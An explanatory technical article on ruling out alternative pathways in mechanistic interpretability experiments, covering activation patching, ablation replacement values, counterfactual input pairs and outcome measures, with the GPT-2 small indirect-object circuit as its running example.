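# Ruling out alternative pathways in causal interpretability experiments

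## Interventions on a network and the alternative pathways that confound them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and no programmer assigns any of them a function. Researchers learn what a part does largely by experiment. They change its activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) while the network runs and watch the output. When the output changes, they attribute some of the behaviour to that part.

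Researchers who intervene on part of a network can draw the wrong conclusion about what it does. The output may change for a reason that has little to do with the function they hypothesized, or it may stay the same even though the part matters. An alternative pathway is any route, other than the claimed one, by which an intervention could change the output or leave it unchanged. Much of the work in designing these experiments goes into ruling out such pathways.

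### The transformer as a causal graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it (it "attends" to them), then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. An MLP layer processes each position separately with a set of neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit,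 the more probable it is as the next token.

If x stands for the vectors that enter a layer with twelve heads, the attention step produces

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

and the MLP step then produces x″ = x′ + m(x′). Each step only adds to x, so the output of every part stays in the stream, available to all later parts. Draw each head and each MLP layer as a node, with an arrow wherever one node's output enters another's input, and the forward pass becomes a causal graph. Every node has an arrow to every node in later layers and one straight to the logits. A component is any part of this graph whose output an experimenter can read and overwrite: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations. A site is the exact place of an intervention, meaning the component, its layer and the token position.

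The first difficulty is that the graph is dense. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A change in the output of one head in the tenth layer, at the last token of the prompt, can pass straight to the logits. It can also pass through the MLP layer that follows, and then through one of the 12 heads and the MLP layer in each of the two remaining layers, in any combination. That makes 2 × 13 × 2 × 13 × 2 = 1,352 routes, only one of them direct. For a head in the first layer, there are quadrillions of routes, even at a single token position.

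### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the other. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the indirect object, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

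A circuit is a set of components that carry out a behaviour together. The circuit proposed for this task contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Group of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one token forward |
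| Duplicate Token Heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Induction Heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went", where the Previous Token Heads left their copy, and so produce the same signal by a longer way |
| S-Inhibition Heads | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from that name |
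| Name Mover Heads | The final "to" | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | The final "to" | Attend to names in the same way but lower their score |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | The final "to" | Normally do not move the name, but take over when an experimenter removes the Name Mover Heads |

Researchers have tested intervention methods on this task ever since, partly because the circuit is small enough to hold in mind and partly because the difficulties it raised were instructive.

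### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from a run on a different input. Suppose the claim is that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, numbering from zero) is a Name Mover Head and copies "Mary" to the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a general procedure, which for this claim goes as follows.

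1. Choose two prompts. The clean input is the sentence about Mary and John, on which the behaviour occurs. The counterfactual input is a matched sentence on which it does not, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
2. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save the output of head 9.9 at the last token.
3. Run the model on the clean input. When the computation reaches head 9.9 at the last token, replace its output with the saved vector, then let all later layers compute as usual.
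4. Read off the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" and compare it with the clean run without a patch.

If the logit difference falls, head 9.9 has an effect on this prompt, and researchers then repeat the experiment over many prompts and heads. Putting counterfactual activations into a clean run, as here, is called noising. Denoising puts clean activations into a counterfactual run to see whether the behaviour returns. Both methods change one site, but much information still travels around it. In the noising experiment, the other eleven heads in layer 9 still produce their clean outputs, and the residual stream still carries the clean outputs of every earlier layer. Everything that carries information around the patched component is called the bypass.

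### What overwriting settles

Recording head 9.9 over many prompts can show whether its activation predicts the right answer, but not whether it causes that answer, because a common cause could produce both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the dial and also brings the storm, so the dial predicts storms without causing them. If someone sets the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, it no longer predicts storms. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | dial = x) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(dial = x)) equals P(storm). Setting a variable removes every arrow into it from the causal graph and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

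Components of a transformer often share a common cause. The S-Inhibition Heads feed all the Name Mover Heads, so the outputs of two Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 9.9, should rise and fall together, and a recording of 9.9 alone might reflect what 9.6 does. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which asks interpretability researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference, describes the same problem for refusals. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, earlier layers may encode some other concept that drives both.

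Patching head 9.9 removes this confound because it sets the head's output to its value on the counterfactual input, whatever the S-Inhibition Heads computed on the clean input. The S-Inhibition Heads still affect the logits through head 9.6, but they do so in the same way in the unpatched run, so this effect cancels when the two runs are compared. Any difference between the runs must therefore come from the change to 9.9's output.

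Patching a node can show that an effect began there, but not which path it took afterwards. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A affects B directly and also affects C, which in turn affects B. Overwriting A and reading B gives the total effect over both paths. For example, suppose B = A + C and C = 2A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 3, but the direct path accounts for only 1 of the 3. If instead C = −A, raising A by 1 leaves B unchanged, although A has the same direct effect as before. An experimenter who sees only the total effect would call A important in the first network and irrelevant in the second.

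Philosophers of science have set out conditions that an intervention must meet before a change in the outcome counts as evidence of causation. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock has four conditions for an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y. The intervention must be the only thing that fixes the value of X. It must not affect Y by any route that avoids X. No cause of the intervention may affect Y by such a route. The other causes of Y must keep their values, except any on the path from X to Y.

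The requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through X matters most here. The standard illustration is the placebo effect. A doctor gives patients a drug, and they recover entirely because of the experience of being treated. The doctor fully controlled who took the drug, but giving it also affected the outcome by another route.

An activation patch satisfies these conditions almost by construction when X is the activation itself. The software changes only the vector at one site, and the same prompt can run with and without the patch. But researchers usually want to claim that the head's copy of the name causes the output, and the name is only part of what the vector holds. For that variable the condition can easily fail, because the patch may affect the output through something else it changed at the same site. The conditions also allow everything downstream of X to change,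 so a patch on head 9.9 can meet all of them without ruling out any of the 1,352 routes.

### Five competing explanations

If patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, there are at least five possible explanations besides the experimenter's conclusion that the head copies "Mary" to the output.

- The patch carries extra information. The sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie lacks the name "Mary", but it also lacks a repeated name. The saved activation brings in whatever the head computed from either difference, and the fall in logit difference could come from the missing repetition.
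- The effect runs through a different path. Head 9.9 might act on a head in layer 10 or 11 that does the actual copying. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that two quite different structures look identical in ordinary patching: one where A acts on the output only through B, and one where A acts directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal.
- The disturbance itself changes the output. Later layers have to work with a vector that does not fit the rest of the run, and they may misbehave whatever the vector contains.
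- The patch opens a dormant pathway, a route that can affect the output but that the model does not use on natural inputs.
- The rest of the network interacts with the change or compensates for it. Backup Name Mover Heads may make up part of the loss, in which case the measured effect is too small. More generally, the effect of a component can depend on what the bypass carries at the time.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate both disturbance and compensation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, whereas permanently damaging the same region caused only temporary deficits. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, which made the song seem more dependent on that region than it was. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing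 the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes). A single patch gives evidence of relevance. To identify the role, an experimenter needs predictions that differ between the competing explanations, such as which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

Even after all five explanations are ruled out, "head 9.9 does it" could mean that the head is sufficient, necessary or unique. A component is sufficient if restoring its clean activation in a counterfactual run brings the behaviour back. It is necessary if replacing its clean activation in a clean run breaks the behaviour. It is unique if no other component or set of components could produce the same effect. Heimersheim and Nanda associate denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity, and stress that neither result implies the other.

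A component can be sufficient to restore a behavior under denoising even when the behavior also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier computation. The head is also essential, but denoising it alone restores nothing.

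The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a whole circuit sufficient if the behaviour survives when an experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted run, and necessary if removing the circuit degrades the behaviour. It also reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. The indirect-object circuit does comparatively well on the measure used to test it, the logit difference. With every head outside the circuit fixed at an average value, the logit difference stays within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full value.

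Redundancy is the simplest way a component can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose a score is the sum of two components' contributions, and the answer flips once the score exceeds 0.5. Each component contributes 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. Patching either one into the counterfactual run raises the score from 0 to 1 and flips the answer, so each is sufficient. Ablating (removing) either one from the clean run lowers the score from 2 to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for components that add linearly into such a score. Patching a component changes the score by its weight times the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its weight times its activation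 on one input. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other.

Real models can also contain separate groups of neurons that each suffice to change an answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step riddles, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba", in three small language models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step alone. This switched the model's preference to the intermediate name in 10 of 11 riddles for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that still flipped the answer ranged from one neuron to eight. Among the riddles that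 the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

The result is strong evidence against reading a successful group patch as identifying the neurons responsible. However, Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing logits and did not check them by generating text. The 12 neurons also came from a search for strong effects, so neurons outside the group could add more alternatives. Activations from an unrelated riddle also cut the logit difference substantially, which suggests that part of the effect was disruption.

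Researchers disagree somewhat about how much necessity a patch can show. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching identifies a sufficient means of controlling the behaviour, and that necessity is a stronger, counterfactual claim that the output for this prompt would have been different without the component. That claim needs a model of what stays fixed. They still recommend noising alongside denoising as a practical step. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a neural network is a deterministic program and an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the component overwritten. But the experimenter still has to decide what "without the component" means. The replacement could be zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and these may give different answers. Uniqueness is harder to show, because it is a claim about all the components nobody patched. According to the textbook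 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a successful patch does not prove that the patched variable is the only cause, and a failed patch does not prove that it is irrelevant.

### The assumptions behind a patch

Causal claims from patching depend on conditions that the patch does not test. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) urge interpretability researchers to disclose such conditions, and they name three for activation patching. Circuit completeness means that the targeted components account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. Metric sufficiency means that the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, reflects the property the claim is about.

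The indirect-object circuit shows that the completeness assumption is hard to satisfy. Wang and colleagues analyzed only attention heads. When they knocked out MLP layers one at a time, only the loss of the first seriously hurt performance, but knocking out all the later MLP layers together left the model unable to do the task. Some of the causal effect therefore passes through components that the circuit leaves out. The three assumptions also omit two of the five explanations above, the extra information that a patch brings along and the disturbance it causes.

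Lin and Liu checked whether researchers state such assumptions by auditing ten well-known interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (a method for splitting activations into simpler features), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the causal claim. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partially. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these counts do not estimate how common the practices are, because they chose the papers deliberately and a single coder rated them.

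An extension to 30 papers used two coders, who worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Again they found no dedicated section in any paper, but this result was almost guaranteed, since an abstract can hardly show whether the main text contains one. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper discloses its assumptions, with a low Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements. Papers on activation patching did best under the stricter rule, with two of seven making this substitution.

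The audit is also hard on Wang and colleagues. It records no test in their paper that could have falsified the causal claim, and it gives the number of patched heads as 10, although the circuit has 26. But they did test completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Random removals revealed little difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, nearly the size of the original effect. They reported this as a failure. It would be fairer to fault the paper for not calling completeness an assumption than for leaving it untested.

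In a pilot study of the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger causal claims than the methods supported, for instance when a paper calls a set of components "the circuit" based on a patching result. They rated the strength of each claim by mapping verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto levels of causal evidence. Many authors may use those verbs loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false conclusions.

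## Choosing the input pair, the replacement value and the outcome measure

Planning a patch means choosing which two inputs to run, what value to write into the site, and which number to read from the output. These choices determine how many competing explanations remain possible when the output changes, and they can make the same component look important in one experiment and irrelevant in another.

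### What an input pair isolates

Let a(x) be a component's output on the clean input and a(x′) its output on the counterfactual input. Noising the component amounts to adding the difference a(x′) − a(x) to the residual stream. Anything the component computes identically on both inputs cancels, leaving everything it computes differently, including differences the experimenter did not consider.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how much the choice of input pair matters. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, but may not affect how it recalls the fact. A pair that differs only in "the city of" and "the country of" shows where the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to look up.

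In the indirect-object task, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. For the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they could do this with a signal that carries the name itself ("avoid John") or one that carries its position in the first clause ("avoid the second name"). Both signals lead to "Mary", so distinguishing them requires counterfactual inputs that change the name and its position separately.

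| Counterfactual input | Correct answer | Repeated name | Place of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | John | Changes to Mary | Changes to first |
| When **John and Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | John | Changes to Mary | Still second |
| When **John and Mary** went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Still John | Changes to first |
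| When **Alice and Bob** went to the store, **Bob** gave a drink to | Alice | Changes to Bob | Still second |
| When **Alice and Bob** went to the store, **Charlie** gave a drink to | None | No repeated name | No repeated name |

Changing only the giver of the drink alters both the name and its position, so a patch from that prompt mixes the two signals. Swapping the names throughout the sentence changes the name but keeps its position. Patching a head that signals "avoid the second name" then has no effect, because its output is the same on both prompts. Patching a head that signals "avoid John" replaces that signal with "avoid Mary", which lowers the logit difference.

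Changing only the word order does the reverse. The correct answer is "Mary" on both prompts, but a head that signals position now signals "avoid the first name", and in the clean prompt the first name is Mary. Patching that head therefore lowers the logit difference, while patching a head that signals the name has no effect. Requiring counterfactual inputs to have a different answer would rule out this test.

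Replacing all the names with three different ones, as in the patch on head 9.9, changes the most properties of the input. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this for finding and confirming every relevant component, but a component that responds could be tracking any of the properties that changed. They advise small changes while exploring and large ones when confirming a finished circuit, because that test should vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute. The size of the change also affects how much a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network.

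Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that which words are changed in the prompt can determine which attention heads an experiment detects. They denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. When they changed only the name of the person giving the drink, they detected just one of the three main Name Mover Heads using the logit difference. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

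Results depend heavily on the input pair, so benchmarks now fix it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate circuits, built on the MIB benchmark, which gives every example a fixed counterfactual input. This makes the entrants' scores comparable, but a high score is still evidence only about those pairs.

### Separating the letter of an answer from its content

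In a multiple-choice question, the letter of the correct option appears beside its text, so an activation that identifies the correct option could be tracking either. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these possibilities with two kinds of counterfactual input. For example, if the clean prompt lists "(A) white, (B) grey" and white is correct, one condition swaps the letters to give "(B) white, (A) grey", and the other swaps the contents to give "(A) grey, (B) white". The correct letter becomes B in both conditions, but white stays first in the list only when the letters are swapped.

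The experiments patched Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line break after each option, where the model has just finished reading it. A clean activation can go into the counterfactual prompt at the option with the same content or at the option with the same letter. Some runs copied the whole activation, and others copied only its value along one direction, which a probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) had learned to use to predict whether the model would choose that option. A score of 0 means that the patch recovered none of the clean answer's logit, and 1 means all of it.

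| Model | What the patch copies | Matched by | Letters swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Whole activation | Content | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Llama | Whole activation | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Llama | Probe direction | Content | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Llama | Probe direction | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | Whole activation | Content | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Whole activation | Letter | 0.72 | 0.91 |
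| Qwen | Probe direction | Content | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Probe direction | Letter | 0.45 | 0.38 |

With the letters swapped, copying Llama's whole activation works almost equally well under either matching, so this condition alone cannot show what the activation carries. Swapping the contents distinguishes the two matchings, because matching by letter then recovers only 0.18. In Qwen, matching by letter works better than matching by content, so the result for whole activations does not generalise even across two models. The probe direction gives a more consistent result, transferring when matched by letter and failing when matched by content in both models and both conditions.

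Wong and colleagues propose that the models first choose a winning option by its content and later attach the letter. Their evidence for the first step comes mostly from probes. When they shuffled the letters, a probe applied after the last option could still identify the winning content but not the new correct letter. However, patching the information this probe used had a negligible effect at that position and a strong effect only at the last token before the answer. A classifier can therefore read the early choice from the activations, but the experiments do not show that the model acts on it at that point. Wong and colleagues also caution that they used two fairly small models and a single prompt format.

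### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Good counterfactual prompts take work to write, and some tasks have no natural counterfactual. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of factual recall by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (initial vectors) of the subject's tokens, for example "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". Their results pointed to MLP layers in the early middle of the network, at the subject's last token.

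Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, corrupted the subject in each way, and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time. Gaussian noise reproduced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

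They also found that adding noise to the second mention of the subject gave different results from replacing it with the other name on the indirect-object task. Measured by the probability of the correct name, token replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads, while noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although this head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice.

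To see why, Zhang and Nanda examined the attention of the Name Mover Heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the roles of the two names swapped, while under noise the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fully restored the logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only brought it to 0.49 under noise. They concluded that noise removes information and also breaks the mechanism that would use it.

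They called this evidence tentative and did not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks. Part of the gap may also arise because the two methods trace different information, which would not require a breakdown. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves the model with a famous landmark, whereas heavy noise can remove the fact that the subject is a landmark. The attention results are harder to explain this way, because the names in the first clause were intact and the heads still failed to favor one over the other.

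Later researchers mostly switched to matched prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers rarely used Gaussian noise anymore, especially because it can fail to corrupt the prompt. With only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the correct answer.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, kept the single-prompt approach but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fixed vector, fitted so that restoring the component under test would bring back as much of the answer as possible. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% on clean prompts to 12.3% under noise and 8.7% with the fixed vector, so noise had left some of the subject's information in place. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability under noise and 42.6% with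 the fixed vector. For the layers around 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, average recovery fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7% with the fixed vector. The higher peak is partly a product of the fitting, which rewards recovery. The lower values elsewhere are better evidence because the fitting tends to raise recovery.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

Ablation can replace a component's output with a value that doesn't come from a matched prompt. The output can be written as a(x) = μ + d(x), where μ is its average over a set of prompts and d(x) is the part that varies with the input. Different replacement values remove different parts of this sum.

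| Replacement value | What it removes | What it adds | When it leaves the network's normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Both μ and d(x) | Nothing | When the component's usual output is far from zero |
| Dataset mean | d(x) | Nothing specific to any input | When the average resembles no activation that actually occurs |
| Resampled from another input | d(x) | The other input's d(x′) | When the new value conflicts with the rest of the run |
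| Optimised constant | Everything specific to the input | Whatever constant best preserves the output | Possibly always, since nothing ties the constant to real activations |

Zero has no special meaning inside a network, although it is a natural choice for removing something. Later layers learned their weights while receiving μ on every input, so removing μ can disrupt them even if it is irrelevant to the question being asked. A mean can also be abnormal. If a head writes +1 for one name order and −1 for the other, its mean is 0, a value it never produces. A resampled value is a real activation, but it may conflict with the rest of the run. For example, the other heads may still signal "John" while this one signals "Bob".

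Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives later layers contradictory information of a kind that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much the model needs a component should measure the effect of deletion and keep spoofing small.

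Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the single constant a* that does the least damage to the model's predictions over the task. They find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Optimal ablation gives the lowest measured importance of any input-independent replacement. Let g(a) be the average loss when every input receives the value a. Zero ablation scores g(0), mean ablation scores g(μ), and resampling at random scores an average of g over the component's activations. Optimal ablation scores the minimum of g, which cannot be higher than any value of g or any average of its values.

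The choice of replacement value makes a large difference in practice. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual patching, which pairs each prompt with one that has different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

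Li and Janson attribute all the excess loss under the other methods to spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the individual input. But the procedure fits a* to the model's outputs on the task, so the constant can still carry information that is useful across the task, such as a bias towards predicting names. It may also offset damage unrelated to the lost information. This matters most in tests of whole circuits, where the procedure fits constants for many components together. Optimal ablation is therefore best read as a lower bound on importance. The inequality does not support Li and Janson's stronger claim that it isolates the effect of deletion.

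### When zero ablation and resampling disagree

Yavuz found an extreme case of disagreement about the same neurons. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He selected the 12 MLP neurons whose removal seemed to matter most and set them to zero at the last token. This reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect.

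The group also passed checks that usually count in favour of a causal finding. Its neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive (R² = 0.99) and carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions. But the logit difference did not change when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from another capital question, whether or not that question had the same correct letter, or with their mean over other questions.

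The sizes of μ and d(x) explain these results. The neurons' activations had a median magnitude of 2.53 but typically differed from their own mean by only 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a large, nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. Replacing them with values from another question changed almost nothing, because the values were almost the same. The neurons matter to the model, but there is no evidence that they hold information about Paris on these questions. They could, for example, respond to the question format, which every prompt shared.

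Zero ablation and resampling therefore tested different things, and an experimenter who ran only the zero ablation with a random-neuron control could easily have reported a "capital city circuit". Yavuz recommends adding a control that uses activations from other inputs of the same kind. His evidence comes from a single very small model and a few questions, although the same pattern recurred when he repeated the selection on the new questions. Resampling does not always have a smaller effect than zero ablation. In the riddle experiments, replacing the activations of neurons selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B with values from an unrelated riddle did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

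The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no visible difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. When the relevant heads were ablated, the models stopped giving the shifted answers (0% accuracy) and returned to ordinary addition (100%), whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or a replacement specific to each example. This agreement supports the finding about what the heads do, but because the effect was complete, it doesn't show whether the methods would agree on the size of a partial one.

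For smaller effects, the replacement value can change the ranking of components. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a search for the Backup Name Mover Heads ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with means. A method that ablates heads in combination scored at least 0.941 with all four, so in that search, whether heads were ablated alone or in combination mattered more than the replacement value.

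### How circuit scores depend on the ablation method

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, which they call faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads and treating each token position separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these details one at a time and found that the score changed considerably.

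- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of the components' whole outputs, gave substantially higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%, even though this version matches the proposed circuit most closely.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically clear for whole components but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only outside the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
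- The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Computing percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores, with some individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so they are poor evidence that the circuit behaves erratically on those prompts. The wide spread among ordinary prompts is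 a more serious problem for the circuit, because an average near 100% can hide prompts on which it fails.

Some of this sensitivity reflects real differences in what each method tests. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known. One such transformer computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs a connection that carries position information from the input. Position information is the same on every prompt of the same format, so resampling leaves it intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection appears essential.

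An earlier study scored three automatic search algorithms that relied on resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism for choosing between names. This argument applies well to the replacement value, but it does not justify the effect of averaging order, which has nothing to do with the network.

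*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which reports circuits in transformers trained to have few connections, uses mean ablation instead of activation patching for the same reason. Good scores were easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation gave much more complete ones. Activations patched in from a counterfactual prompt carry the information it shares with the clean prompt, so the circuit does not have to compute it. The paper acknowledges that mean ablation can push the network outside its normal range and remove variation that the model needs.

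Zero ablation can also make a set of components look more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which concerns adapting models to languages with little training data, compares several ways of selecting attention heads. When all other heads in Llama-3B were zeroed, one baseline selection preserved accuracy better than the proposed circuit on several languages. But removing that selection did much less harm than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or the selected heads may have been redundant, so the preserved accuracy did not show that the model relies on them.

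One response is to report results from several methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main results and repeats them with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of removing fixed sets of heads and of patching them in both directions, without assuming that any one circuit is independent of the method.

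### How the outcome measure can hide a pathway

Even a well-chosen patch can appear to do nothing if the outcome measure is insensitive to its effect. For example, the Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct name, so restoring the clean output of one of these heads in a counterfactual run should lower the probability of "Mary". But "Mary" is already unlikely in that run, so its probability has little room to fall.

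Zhang and Nanda found this for head 11.10. Under token replacement, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect it with the logit difference, which has no such floor. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and they could not use probability to detect either of the two negative heads they were looking for. Under Gaussian noise the probability was 0.13, which left enough room to detect them.

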